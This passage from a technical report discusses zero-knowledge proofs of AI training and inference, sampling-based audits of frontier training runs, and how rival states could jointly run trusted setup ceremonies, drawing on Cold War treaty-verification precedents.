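The lack of known collusion is weaker evidence of safety than the contrast with the many known software errors suggests. Researchers can find a bug in source code years later, even if nobody ever exploited it, but collusion leaves no trace in the transcript, and proofs made with the trapdoor look like honest ones. Outsiders would learn of collusion only if a participant confessed, investigators found copies of the secrets, or forgers drained a pool of funds. Drained funds immediately revealed the attacks on Veil Cash and Liquid. If a government used a trapdoor to pass an inspection, no missing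 funds would reveal it, and the government would have good reason to keep the method secret for the next inspection.

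## Do proofs about AI training need a ceremony?

Proofs about AI training can work without a ceremony. Whether a system needs one depends on how its prover commits to private data, and commitments without a trapdoor already work for models with 13 billion parameters. The main benefit of a ceremony is shorter proofs, which matter far less for an inspectorate than for a blockchain. The computation needed for proving is the larger obstacle, since nobody has yet proved the complete training run of a large language model.

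### Which claims are about training?

Three kinds of proof about a private model often go by similar names. An inference proof shows that a committed model gave a particular output. An evaluation proof shows that a committed model reaches a stated score on a test. A proof of training shows that a model resulted from a declared procedure. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) write the training claim as M = Train(D), where the prover has committed to both the model M and the data D. The procedure is usually public, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), while the data can stay private.

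Only a proof of training can support a rule about the training process, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on certain data, because very different runs can produce models with the same test score. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves an evaluation, despite the "proof of training" in its title. It deliberately leaves out the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and the update that follows, so the work needed for the proof doesn't grow with the length of the run.

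*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the performance figures that developers report for many such systems. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reviews several more, and Liang and colleagues give the figure for Kaizen, a 2024 system. These figures come from different machines, so only large differences between them mean much.

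| System | What one proof shows | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | The model gave this output | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | The model gave this output | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | The model reaches this score on the auditor's tests | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds for the operations covered |
| zkDL | One training update was correct | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
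| Kaizen | The training iterations were correct | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per iteration |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step was correct | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |

South and colleagues' evaluation system, which uses the tool ezkl, has handled models with up to about 250,000 parameters. *zkDL* (2023) is fast partly because it uses graphics processors (GPUs) and partly because it compresses the proof across layers, training examples and steps.

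VeriLoRA covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on while leaving the base model unchanged. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a model with 7 billion parameters, proving a step took between 5,000 and 11,000 times as long as performing it. Training runs also contain many steps, and at Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 iterations would take almost three years.

Proofs of inference have advanced further than proofs of training. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Xia and colleagues still consider inference proofs for frontier models a research problem because they require so much computation. But they also cite the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

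### Which part of a proof needs a setup?

Most provers for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which needs no setup parameters. The protocol lets a verifier confirm the total of a long list of terms without adding them up. Each entry in a matrix product is such a total, and neural networks consist largely of matrix products.

Suppose g(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2y + 5xy, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1, 3, 4 and 11, and the prover claims that they add up to 19.

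1. The prover adds over y alone and sends the result, 11x + 4. The verifier confirms that x = 0 and x = 1 give 4 + 15 = 19.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 20. Since 11 · 20 + 4 = 224 = 22, the prover must now show that g(20, 0) + g(20, 1) = 22.
3. The prover sends g(20, y) = y + 61. The verifier confirms that 61 + 62 = 123 = 22 and picks a random y, say 7, which gives 68.
4. The verifier confirms that g(20, 7) is 68.

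A prover who claimed a total of 20 would have to send a false line instead of 11x + 4. Two different lines agree at most at one value of x, so a random x would almost certainly expose the difference later. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 such rounds.

The verifier needs the function itself only at the end, for the single value g(20, 7). If g contains a developer's private weights, the prover supplies that value by opening a commitment. This commitment may require a ceremony, since KZG commitments need powers of tau. But Xia and colleagues point out that designers can choose the commitment largely independently of the rest of the proof.

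DeepProve, a prover for small language models, and ZKTorch both use variants of KZG. zkLLM and VeriLoRA, which handle much larger models, use Hyrax-style commitments, which need no ceremony. Hyrax combines the private numbers with unrelated curve points that anyone can derive by hashing a public value. ZKML uses halo2, a proof system that works with either kind of commitment, and Liang and colleagues describe their main protocol using a generic polynomial commitment. The commitment is also the first thing to check for Kaizen, zkDL or any newer system.

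The points must come from hashing. Suppose a programmer instead creates [7] and [30] by multiplying the generator by 7 and 30. A commitment to the weights 3 and 2 is then [7 · 3 + 30 · 2] = [81]. Anyone who knows the 7 and the 30 can work out that the weights 33 and 96 also give [81], and could later switch to that pair.

Xia and colleagues tested three kinds of commitment on the same block of a language model, using a prover that lets people exchange them.

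| Commitment | Source of the parameters | Proof size | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | Powers of tau from a ceremony | 0.90 MB | 14.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Hyrax | Points from hashing | 0.96 MB | 13.5 s | 5.8 s |
| Orion | A hash function alone | 6.56 MB | 9.3 s | 2.4 s |

In this test, the system that relied on a ceremony produced a proof only about 7% smaller than Hyrax's and took slightly longer to make and to check it. The Orion version used a different number system, so the commitment alone does not explain its results. Other designs benefit more from KZG. ZKTorch's proof for a small network was 15 kB and took 0.07 seconds to check, though it took 400 seconds to make.

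### Checking a frontier run by sampling

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang propose proving only a small part of a training run. The trainer would commit to intermediate results throughout the run, and an auditor would then pick some at random for proof. The design covers dense pre-training, the main stage of training for models that use all their weights on every token.

Before the training run, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the initial weights, the dataset and a private specification of a training step. The specification lists the model's layers, the number formats, the order of the data and the random seeds. The weights and the dataset are included in the hash as Merkle roots. To make a Merkle root, the trainer hashes the items in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. The trainer can later show that an item belongs under the root by revealing one hash for each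 round of pairing, or about 30 hashes for a billion items.

During the run, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate numbers per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the resulting roots in a chain. The auditor installs a device on the network cables to separately hash the traffic between computers. Peigné and colleagues warn that without this independent record, a trainer could publish consistent commitments for a calculation that never took place. The trainer also stores recent versions of the weights. Storing 100 versions for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, takes 81 terabytes.

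Training must also be repeatable to the last bit. GPUs round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Ordinary training software lets the order vary, so even an honest trainer might fail to reproduce the committed numbers.

A challenge then proceeds as follows.

1. The auditor signs the current end of the chain, which freezes everything before it, and only then reveals a random choice of step, table and entries.
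2. The trainer reloads the stored weights and repeats the relevant calculation on ordinary GPUs.
3. The trainer gives the resulting numbers to a zkVM as private input.
4. The zkVM confirms that the numbers match the published roots, recalculates the chosen entries and produces a proof.

The zkVM does not repeat the whole training step. Its special circuits reproduce the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, including rounding, at an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Earlier systems first convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point fractions, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed.

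The published roots also link the separate checks. One layer's output must have the same root as the next layer's input, and each new set of weights must follow from the old weights and the calculated changes. At the start, the auditor picks a random batch from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves one complete training step on it.

The trainer can also commit to limits in advance, such as a maximum number of operations. Each proof then updates a running total and compares it with the limit. A few random checks would be enough to find some violations. For example, if a trainer secretly used ten times the declared data, nine out of ten batches would contain undeclared material, and two random checks would find some of it with 99% probability.

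The design needs no ceremony because all its commitments are hashes and the zkVM produces STARKs, which require no trusted setup. The zkVM can combine many proofs into one of about 200 kB by repeatedly proving that it has checked earlier proofs.

### Why 4,605 samples?

One matrix product in a model of this size has about 34 million entries, each the sum of 16,384 products. With exact arithmetic, a verifier could check that C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes far fewer multiplications than recomputing C. With floating-point numbers, even a correct product would fail this check because the two sides add the terms in different orders and round differently. Peigné and colleagues therefore have the zkVM recalculate a random sample of entries.

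If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, k random samples miss all the wrong ones with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ.

For f = 1% and k = 4,605, this is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 8 in 10²¹. The target was 1 in 10²⁰. The 4,605 comes from the approximation ln(10²⁰)/0.01, while the exact formula gives 4,583. Smaller deviations are much harder to catch.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
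|---|---|
| 1% | 8 in 10²¹ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |

These probabilities apply to one table in one challenged step. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné and colleagues suggest a mix of challenges that includes 10 proofs of complete steps and 10,000 checks of single operations. If a trainer completely falsified 1% of the steps, the 10 full proofs would have a 90% chance of missing them all, but the 10,000 small checks would almost certainly find one. A trainer who falsified only one operation in each of those steps would probably escape both kinds of challenge, because every step contains thousands of operations. Peigné and colleagues list as an open problem whether such a small deviation would gain the trainer anything.

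The auditor has to choose the samples. A trainer who derived them by hashing the commitments could keep making small changes to the commitments until the hash selected only correct entries. To match the security of the zkVM's own proofs, with a miss probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, the sample would have to grow to 8,840 entries.

### From 500,000 times to 10%

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. According to Peigné and colleagues, it estimates that zero-knowledge proofs have a roughly 500,000-fold overhead over training. They estimate that their own design would add only 2 to 10%.

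The two estimates measure different things. The 2 to 10% covers the extra work during training, with repeatable arithmetic adding 1.6 to 8.2% and hashing another 0.5 to 1.5%. The suggested mix of challenges would add about $326,000 to a $100 million run.

This is cheap because the trainer proves so little of the run. Proving one complete step, even with sampling inside it, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Performing that step costs about $1,000 if the run has 100,000 steps. Proving every step this way would cost $1.4 billion, and checking every entry would multiply that by roughly 200,000. By these figures, an exhaustive proof would cost about 3 million times as much as the training. The new design's low cost depends on accepting random checks in place of complete proof, so it does not refute the older estimate.

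Nobody has built the full system, and the speed of the zkVM is an estimate. Peigné and colleagues measured the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic, but on a model with 7 billion parameters and only eight GPUs. It rose from 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. Large runs also split single layers across several GPUs, and repeatable methods of exchanging data between those GPUs currently reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89%.

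The estimate of the proving work may also be too low. It includes six Merkle openings for each sampled entry, but recalculating an entry takes thousands of input numbers, each of which must match a published root. If every input needed its own opening, at 1,500 constraints each, proving would take about thirty times as much work. The trainer could avoid most of this extra work by grouping whole rows under a single hash, but the estimate is based on trees with one leaf per number.

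Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, and list thirteen open problems. They consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest, because nobody has demonstrated one in native floating-point arithmetic, even for a million-parameter model. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that activate only some of their weights for each token. A proof about a declared run also can't rule out an undeclared run elsewhere.

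### What do hash-based proofs assume?

A hash-based prover treats its data as a polynomial, evaluates it at, say, four times as many points as necessary, and publishes the Merkle root of the resulting table. The extra points make cheating detectable because the tables of two different polynomials differ in at least three quarters of their entries. The verifier opens random entries to test whether the table is close to that of a genuine polynomial.

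Such proofs rely on the hash function rather than elliptic curves, so Xia and colleagues consider them plausibly secure against quantum computers. The choice of hash function still matters. Peigné and colleagues use Poseidon for the training data because one application takes about 75 constraints, compared with 7,500 for the standard SHA-256, but Poseidon is much newer, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses.

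Many systems also rely on unproved conjectures to keep their proofs short. With a table four times the necessary length, a cheating prover can survive each random opening with probability roughly 1/2 under the proved bounds, while the most optimistic conjecture put this at about 1/4. To bring the probability of surviving every opening down to 2⁻¹²⁸, the verifier needs about 128 openings under the proved bounds and 64 under the conjecture.

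*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the strongest versions of these conjectures and proposed slightly weaker ones. This removed the justification for the most aggressive settings of hash-based proofs, but it did not break such proofs in general. An inspectorate could use the proved bounds instead. That would roughly double the part of the proof that contains the openings, which is a minor drawback when the whole proof is a few hundred kilobytes.

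Slow proving is a bigger practical problem. According to Xia and colleagues, committing to a polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients and proving one statement about it takes almost eight minutes on a fast server processor. They found no hash-based prover with public code that could handle a large language model from end to end.

### Letting the verifier choose the challenges

The sumcheck example is secure only if the prover doesn't know in advance that x will be 20. A prover who knew this could claim a total of 20 instead of 19 and send the false line 55x + 33. This line passes the first check, because 33 + 88 = 121 = 20, and at x = 20 it gives 22, the same value as the honest line. The prover can then complete the remaining steps honestly.

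Non-interactive proofs take their challenges from a hash of the earlier messages, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. For example, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses it in ZK-DeepSeek, its system for proving inference. Security proofs for the method usually treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) turned this gap into an attack on a standard proof system, a non-interactive version of GKR. GKR is a protocol that chains sumchecks through the layers of a calculation. The attack puts the hash function inside the calculation being proved, so that the calculation can compute the challenges that will be used to check it. For any program, an attacker can construct another that behaves identically on every input but for which the attacker can prove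 a false output.

The attack matters here because most provers for large models belong to the GKR family. The attack requires the prover to influence how the program is written, so a verifier who fixes a simple program in advance is much safer. Using a ceremony for the commitments wouldn't help, because the weakness is in how the challenges are generated. Groth16 avoids the problem because its parameters already contain the random point, τ, in hidden form, so it needs no such challenges.

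An interactive proof removes the weakness because the verifier sends fresh random challenges after the prover has committed to each message. Melissaris and colleagues built one for the complete training of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Their version uses fixed-point arithmetic and stays within 1% of the standard software's accuracy. They also found that a dishonest prover could get a false training record past the checks in earlier systems by making numbers overflow and wrap around, so they added range checks to prevent this.

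Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, give a theoretical method that works directly with rounded numbers. The verifier learns that a claimed result is close to the exact one, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. They can add zero knowledge by assuming only that one-way functions exist, which is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. But the precision their analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of consecutive layers in the calculation, so a complete training run, with its long sequence of dependent steps, would be very demanding. The method also doesn't show that the GPUs performed a particular sequence of operations, which is what Peigné and colleagues want to check.

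The main disadvantage of interaction is that the proof convinces only the party that chose the challenges. A third state that reads the transcript later cannot rule out that the prover and verifier agreed on the challenges beforehand. Several states could solve this by generating each challenge together. Each state would commit to a random number, then all would reveal their numbers, and the sum would be the challenge. They could also use a random beacon if the prover published its commitments first. Neither method creates a trapdoor that someone must destroy.

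### When does a ceremony return?

Some zkVMs turn a transparent proof, a STARK, into a Groth16 proof at the end. Checking a STARK is a calculation, so the prover can write the check as a Groth16 circuit and prove that it has a STARK that passes. SP1, which Google used for its claims about quantum circuits, works this way, and RISC Zero, which Peigné and colleagues take as their reference zkVM, offers the same step. The circuit describes only the STARK verifier, so one circuit-specific setup serves every program until the developers change that verifier.

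This final step shrinks the proof from about 200 kB to a few hundred bytes, but it adds a second way to cheat. Anyone with the Groth16 trapdoor could forge the short proof without a STARK proof, even if the STARK system is sound. The compressed proof also keeps the weaknesses of the original STARK, including any in how its challenges are generated.

An inspectorate has little reason to accept this risk to get smaller proofs. Even if each of the roughly 10,600 challenges in the suggested mix produced its own 200 kB proof, the total would be about 2 GB, compared with the 81 terabytes of weights that the trainer already has to store. A single proof would take less than two seconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second connection. Only a few dozen states might need to check it, far fewer than the thousands of computers that follow a blockchain.

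Secrecy is a better reason to want short proofs. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspected states physically limit how much data leaves the monitoring equipment, and a 200 kB proof has far more room for a hidden message than a 192-byte one. But the inspected state generates the proof on its own computers, so it can examine the prover's software and control what goes out.

The longer proof also may not be zero-knowledge. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short. A STARK that isn't zero-knowledge could reveal information about the weights. Wrapping it in Groth16 would hide that information, but a state could avoid the ceremony by insisting on a STARK implementation that is itself zero-knowledge.

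Inspectors could therefore check the STARK and leave the compressed proof to anyone who wants a short public record. If states accepted only the compressed proof, or chose a KZG-based prover such as DeepProve, they would have to decide who generates the parameters. A state that was the only verifier could generate them itself, but rival states would need a procedure they all trust.

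## Could rival states generate parameters together?

No government, treaty body or research paper appears to have proposed a trusted setup ceremony between states. Published plans for checking agreements on AI rely on other methods. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Peigné and colleagues designed their proofs of training with international agreements in mind, but the proofs use hash functions and need no ceremony. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative second choice, to use if they mature. The analysis below is therefore based on the mathematics of ceremonies, the record of past ones and the history of arms control.

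The broader idea of rivals cooperating on verification is less unusual. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that research on AI verification may be particularly suitable for cooperation. They also warn that a partner could hide backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. A ceremony largely avoids this risk because the participants need to share only a specification and a series of public lists.

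### Each state needs to trust only itself

Suppose states A and B agree to limit their training runs and to send each other proofs about them. They generate the parameters together, A with the secret a and B with the secret b, so that τ = ab. When A checks a proof from B, it should assume that B kept b. B still can't use b to forge a proof as long as it never learns a. A therefore doesn't have to trust B, B's computers or any observers B invited.

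In a ceremony, each state needs to trust only its own chips. Few other forms of joint verification have this property. One proposal is to repeat parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "a tall order". Another is confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even from the computer's owner. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, points out that users then have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they manage its keys. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on AI treaties, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, even after decades of arms control talks, but each felt safe enough with its own chips.

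The argument is weaker if a state's own secret can leak. In a public ceremony with 87 participants, another participant's honest contribution may still protect a verifier whose secret leaked, but a ceremony between two rivals has no other participants to provide that protection. B may well have kept its own secret, b, so a single theft from A would give B the trapdoor. The thief would be a national intelligence service, which might need only one disloyal official.

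A can reduce this risk by contributing several times, through agencies that share no staff, software or hardware. If A uses three agencies and B has a 5% chance of stealing each one's secret independently, B's chance of stealing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Extra contributions can't weaken the parameters, so B has no security reason to object.

A should also delete its own secrets, although B can't check whether it did. If A keeps a copy of a, it can forge proofs only if it also obtains b, and B could steal the copy in the meantime. A government that mainly wants protection will therefore delete the copy. An intelligence agency that expects to steal b one day might prefer to keep it, but the copy is useless for forging proofs if B has deleted b.

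### What about states that did not contribute?

A third state, C, may want to check the same proofs, but it is in a weaker position because it contributed no secret to the parameters.

| Who checks B's proof | Who could deceive them with a forged proof |
|---|---|
| A, which contributed | B, if it stole A's secret |
| C, which did not contribute | B, if it stole A's secret or A helped |
| An agency that did not contribute | B, if it stole A's secret or A helped |
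| C or an agency, after contributing | B, if it obtained the secrets of A and of the new contributor |

C has to ask whether A and B would ever cooperate against it. They may be enemies in most respects but still share an interest in deceiving everyone else. For example, the two leading AI powers might both want to exceed a limit they urge other states to accept.

Collusion would be risky for the rivals, because if A simply gave a to B, B could also deceive A. But they could avoid this by secretly making separate parameters for the proofs they send each other. They could also use secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their secrets without revealing them to each other. Each forged proof would then require the consent of both, and neither would ever learn τ. Their rivalry therefore gives C some protection, but far less assurance than A gets from its own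 contribution.

The best remedy is for C to contribute as well. If C lacks the means, A and B could still help by adding their contributions to the latest list from Perpetual Powers of Tau. To deceive C, they would then also need the secrets of about 80 earlier participants. Using the existing list would not reduce A's or B's security, whoever those participants were.

An international agency would be in the same position as C. If it contributes, it protects itself and any state that trusts its staff and computers. Some states may not trust them, since such agencies recruit from their member states, including the rivals, but those states can add their own contributions. The agency should also give its members the proofs themselves. If it only announces that it has checked them, its members have to trust the announcement, however good the parameters are.

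### Two rivals on their own can do without a ceremony

If A and B are the only verifiers, they can use a simpler arrangement in which each state makes the parameters for the proofs it will receive from the other. Before using the other side's parameters, each state checks that they are well formed, since malformed ones could leak its private data. The states don't have to take turns, and neither can delay the other's work.

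This is just as secure as a joint ceremony between the two. B can deceive A only by stealing A's secret, which is A's own τ in the simple arrangement and a in the joint ceremony. B's contribution to the ceremony, b, doesn't protect A from B, because B knows it. C also gains nothing from a joint ceremony that only A and B attend, because B needs A's help or A's secret to deceive C in either case. The only difference is that the joint ceremony produces one set of parameters instead of two.

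The advantage of a joint ceremony grows with the number of verifiers. If n states all check one another using separate parameters, each has to prove every claim n − 1 times, so one claim from each state takes n(n − 1) proofs. With joint parameters, it takes n. Two states need two proofs either way, but with separate parameters ten states need 90 proofs instead of 10, and thirty states need 870 instead of 30.

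How much this matters depends on the proof system. If the states use Groth16 only to compress a STARK, the prover can generate the computationally intensive STARK once and repeat only the compression for each verifier. If they use a prover based on KZG commitments, the commitments depend on the parameters, so the prover must repeat much more of the work. The verifiers must also check that all the proofs are about the same model, for instance by requiring each proof to include the same hash of the weights.

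A proof that many states can check is also more useful in a dispute. Suppose state A accuses state B of breaking the agreement, and B shows state C a valid proof made with A's parameters. C has good reason to believe B, since A is unlikely to have helped B forge it. But if A and B both vouch for the proof, C can't rule out that they forged it together. If C has contributed to joint parameters, it can check the proof without considering anyone's motives.

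The designers of treaty monitoring systems faced a similar choice when protecting sensor data from tampering. With an ordinary secret key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, which is acceptable if only one party needs convincing. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, recommends public-key methods for multilateral monitoring. These methods let many states check the same data without being able to forge it.

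Some states may still prefer separate parameters. If A keeps its τ and B doesn't sign the proofs it gives A, A cannot use those proofs to convince anyone else, because A could have forged them. B might find this less embarrassing than a proof that anyone can check.

### What would a ceremony between ten states involve?

The states would first have to agree on a proof system, a curve and a maximum circuit size. The curve must be secure in its own right, because a weak curve remains weak however many participants are honest. Universal parameters require no further choices, but for Groth16 the states must also agree on the circuit. Each state should generate the circuit independently from public source code and confirm that the results are identical.

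The circuit doesn't have to reveal anything about a state's models. In Peigné and colleagues' design, the same public checking program works for every model, and a Groth16 circuit for compressing the proofs would describe only the STARK verifier.

**Software and hardware.** Each state should write its own programs for making and checking contributions. The states can test these programs together in a rehearsal with published secrets. In the earlier example, every program that applies the secret 12 to the list (7, 49) should return (84, 87). A rehearsal finds accidental mistakes, but it can't find a program that works correctly only in rehearsals, so no state should run a program it hasn't written or thoroughly examined.

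Few states can manufacture advanced chips, but contributing to a ceremony doesn't require them. A state could use an old processor made before anyone had thought of the treaty, so nobody could have designed a backdoor in it for this purpose. Even if the processor ran at a tenth of normal speed, a 25-minute calculation would take only about four hours.

Each state should do its calculation on its own territory. Foreign observers could not confirm that the state had deleted its secret, and they might bring equipment to record the computer's emissions. The public checks on each contribution work just as well from a distance.

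Past ceremonies give a rough idea of how much data and time this would take. The table assumes that each of the ten states contributes three times, for a total of 30 contributions made one after another.

| Parameters | Basis for the estimate | Data per contribution | Time per contribution | 30 contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal list or first phase, for 2²⁸ constraints | Perpetual Powers of Tau | 97 GB down, 49 GB up | about 24 hours | 30 days |
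| Universal list or first phase, for 2²⁴ constraints | The same, divided by 16 | 6 GB down, 3 GB up | 1.5 hours | 2 days |
| Second phase to compress a STARK | RISC Zero | 3.5 GB | 25 minutes | half a day |
| Second phase for a very large application | DeGate | 370 GB | 14 hours | 17.5 days |

The figures for past ceremonies come from Wang and colleagues. Scaling the amount of data by circuit size seems reasonable. This method gives 1.1 GB for the 2²¹ constraints of Sapling's first phase, after adjusting for a curve whose points take up 50% more space, and participants actually handled that amount. The times are less certain because they depend on the machine. In the first phase of a ceremony for Filecoin, a data storage network, participants handled 77 GB in about three hours.

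The computing for parameters to compress STARKs would take two or three days if 2²⁴ constraints are enough. Couriers and checks would take longer. If each state had two days in each phase to receive the list, make its three contributions and let the others check them, the ceremony would take 40 days.

The order in which the states contribute makes almost no difference to security, so they could draw lots. A state that goes early has to check afterwards that the final list builds on its contribution, while the last state knows this immediately.

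A state might refuse to take its turn or report one technical fault after another. Wang and colleagues explain that in an ordinary ceremony, the other participants can see who is responsible, wait until a time limit expires and continue without that participant. The others lose no work, since the last valid list is still available.

Excluding a government is more delicate. If the others finish without B, they can still rely on B's proofs, because B's contribution would never have protected them from B. Only B loses protection as a verifier. B could then complain that it can't trust the others' proofs and withhold its own in return. The treaty should therefore set a time limit for each turn, offer one later slot to a state that misses it, and specify that missing both does not release a state from its obligations. During the ceremony, the states could use separate parameters or transparent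 proofs, so that none of them can gain time for a secret training run by stalling.

**Publication.** Every state should sign its contributions and keep a complete transcript. For the largest list in the table, the transcript would hold 30 contributions of 49 GB each, or about 1.5 TB, which fits on one hard drive. The treaty could include a hash of the final parameters, which each state would check against the parameters in its own verifier.

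**New members.** With universal parameters, a new state adds its contribution to the latest list, and everyone uses the result from an agreed date. This is harder with Groth16, because a newcomer that wants to rely only on itself must contribute to both phases, and all ten existing members would then have to repeat the second phase. It would make sense to admit new members on a fixed date, perhaps once a year.

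A newcomer also can't rely on proofs made before it joined, so the treaty should require provers to keep the private records needed to prove old claims again.

The same rule is needed if a state reports that its secret has leaked, since its rivals would have to redo the old proofs. A state could report a leak in bad faith to burden its rivals or cast doubt on proofs it dislikes. The treaty might therefore limit how many proofs a state can ask others to repeat.

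**Repetition.** The states would rarely need to replace universal parameters, but they would have to repeat the second phase of a Groth16 setup whenever the zkVM's developers changed the STARK verifier, perhaps urgently to fix a security flaw. Each repetition would give every member another chance to cause delay. The states could accept uncompressed STARKs in the meantime, but if that works well, they may question whether they need compressed ones.

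### What have rivals shared before?

Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, developed a version of the self-trust argument during the Cold War. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), detecting small underground nuclear tests in a large country requires seismic stations inside its borders. The host state might falsify the stations' data, but it also has to worry that the monitoring state will use the stations to send out other secrets.

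*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a method that addresses both concerns. The station adds a fixed pattern, such as 16 zero bits, to each reading and encrypts the result with a key that the host does not have. The host gets a different key that can only decrypt, so it can read every message before forwarding it. A message the host invents has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something with the 16 zeros in the right place.

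*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States considered a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons found that such a system could still leak secrets. If two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same reading, the choice between them conveys one hidden bit, and the host sees nothing unusual. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018) adds that the United States never used the system, reportedly because of its cost, and that one reader doubted whether the missiles were really Minutemen.

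Contributions to a ceremony can carry hidden messages too, because a participant has about 2²⁵⁵ secrets to choose from. This is harmless if a state runs its own program on a computer that holds nothing else of value. But if it ran a rival's program on a computer with access to classified files, the program could choose the "random" secret so that the published list leaked information from those files.

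In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons presented a complete solution for sensor data. The parties share a sensor and can all read its data, but each authenticates the data through its own channel, so each party "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed". An undetectable forgery requires all the parties to collude, as it does in a trusted setup ceremony.

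A ceremony is easier in one respect, because a participant can delete its secret within hours, whereas authentication keys must stay secret for as long as the sensor operates. But Simmons assumed that the sensor worked correctly. The corresponding problem for AI is to connect a proof with the computers that did the training, and a ceremony can't help with that because it includes no sensor.

Warhead inspections show how hard it is for rivals to share a device. The inspector wants to know whether a container holds a real warhead, and the owner wants to hide the warhead's shape and composition. One solution is an information barrier, an enclosure around the detector that keeps sensitive measurements inside and releases only agreed information. But the barrier also stops the inspector from seeing much of what the detector does, which makes it harder to confirm that the detector is genuine.

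*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device called the Red Box, which confirms that data came from authentic monitoring equipment and then signs them. The host reviews the signed data and decides what to forward to the inspector, who can check the signatures. The two sides share the equipment, so a hidden flaw in it could harm either of them. States in a ceremony share no equipment, so a flaw in state A's computer exposes A and anyone who relied on A's contribution, but not state B.

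The internet's root key ceremonies resemble a trusted setup more closely, though mostly superficially. The root key is the starting point for the digital signatures that protect internet domain names. ICANN, which coordinates those names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. Since 2010, volunteers from several countries have attended the ceremonies at which ICANN uses it. At each site, seven volunteers control access to the smart cards that activate the devices, and at least three of them must take part.

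The volunteers share one key, one set of devices and one procedure, and each controls only access to a card. Wang and colleagues leave these events out of their survey because the events are signing ceremonies, which the organisers must repeat periodically. The key therefore has to be kept, whereas the secret in a trusted setup should be destroyed. A country that distrusts ICANN's devices also can't protect itself by adding its own secret. The volunteers attend as members of the internet community, not as agents of their governments. The ceremonies still show that people from many countries can follow a detailed cryptographic procedure together for years, which is useful experience for an interstate ceremony.

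The closest political precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the power of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two governments agreed on the procedures. Each side brought its own instruments and kept its weapon designs secret. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control agreements.

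A ceremony would require less access than this, since no foreign scientist has to visit anyone's laboratory. But errors in measuring an explosion are easier to discover, because analysts can compare several instruments' records of the same event. No such comparison can show that a participant's secret has leaked. Analysts for the international network that monitors nuclear tests similarly compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014).

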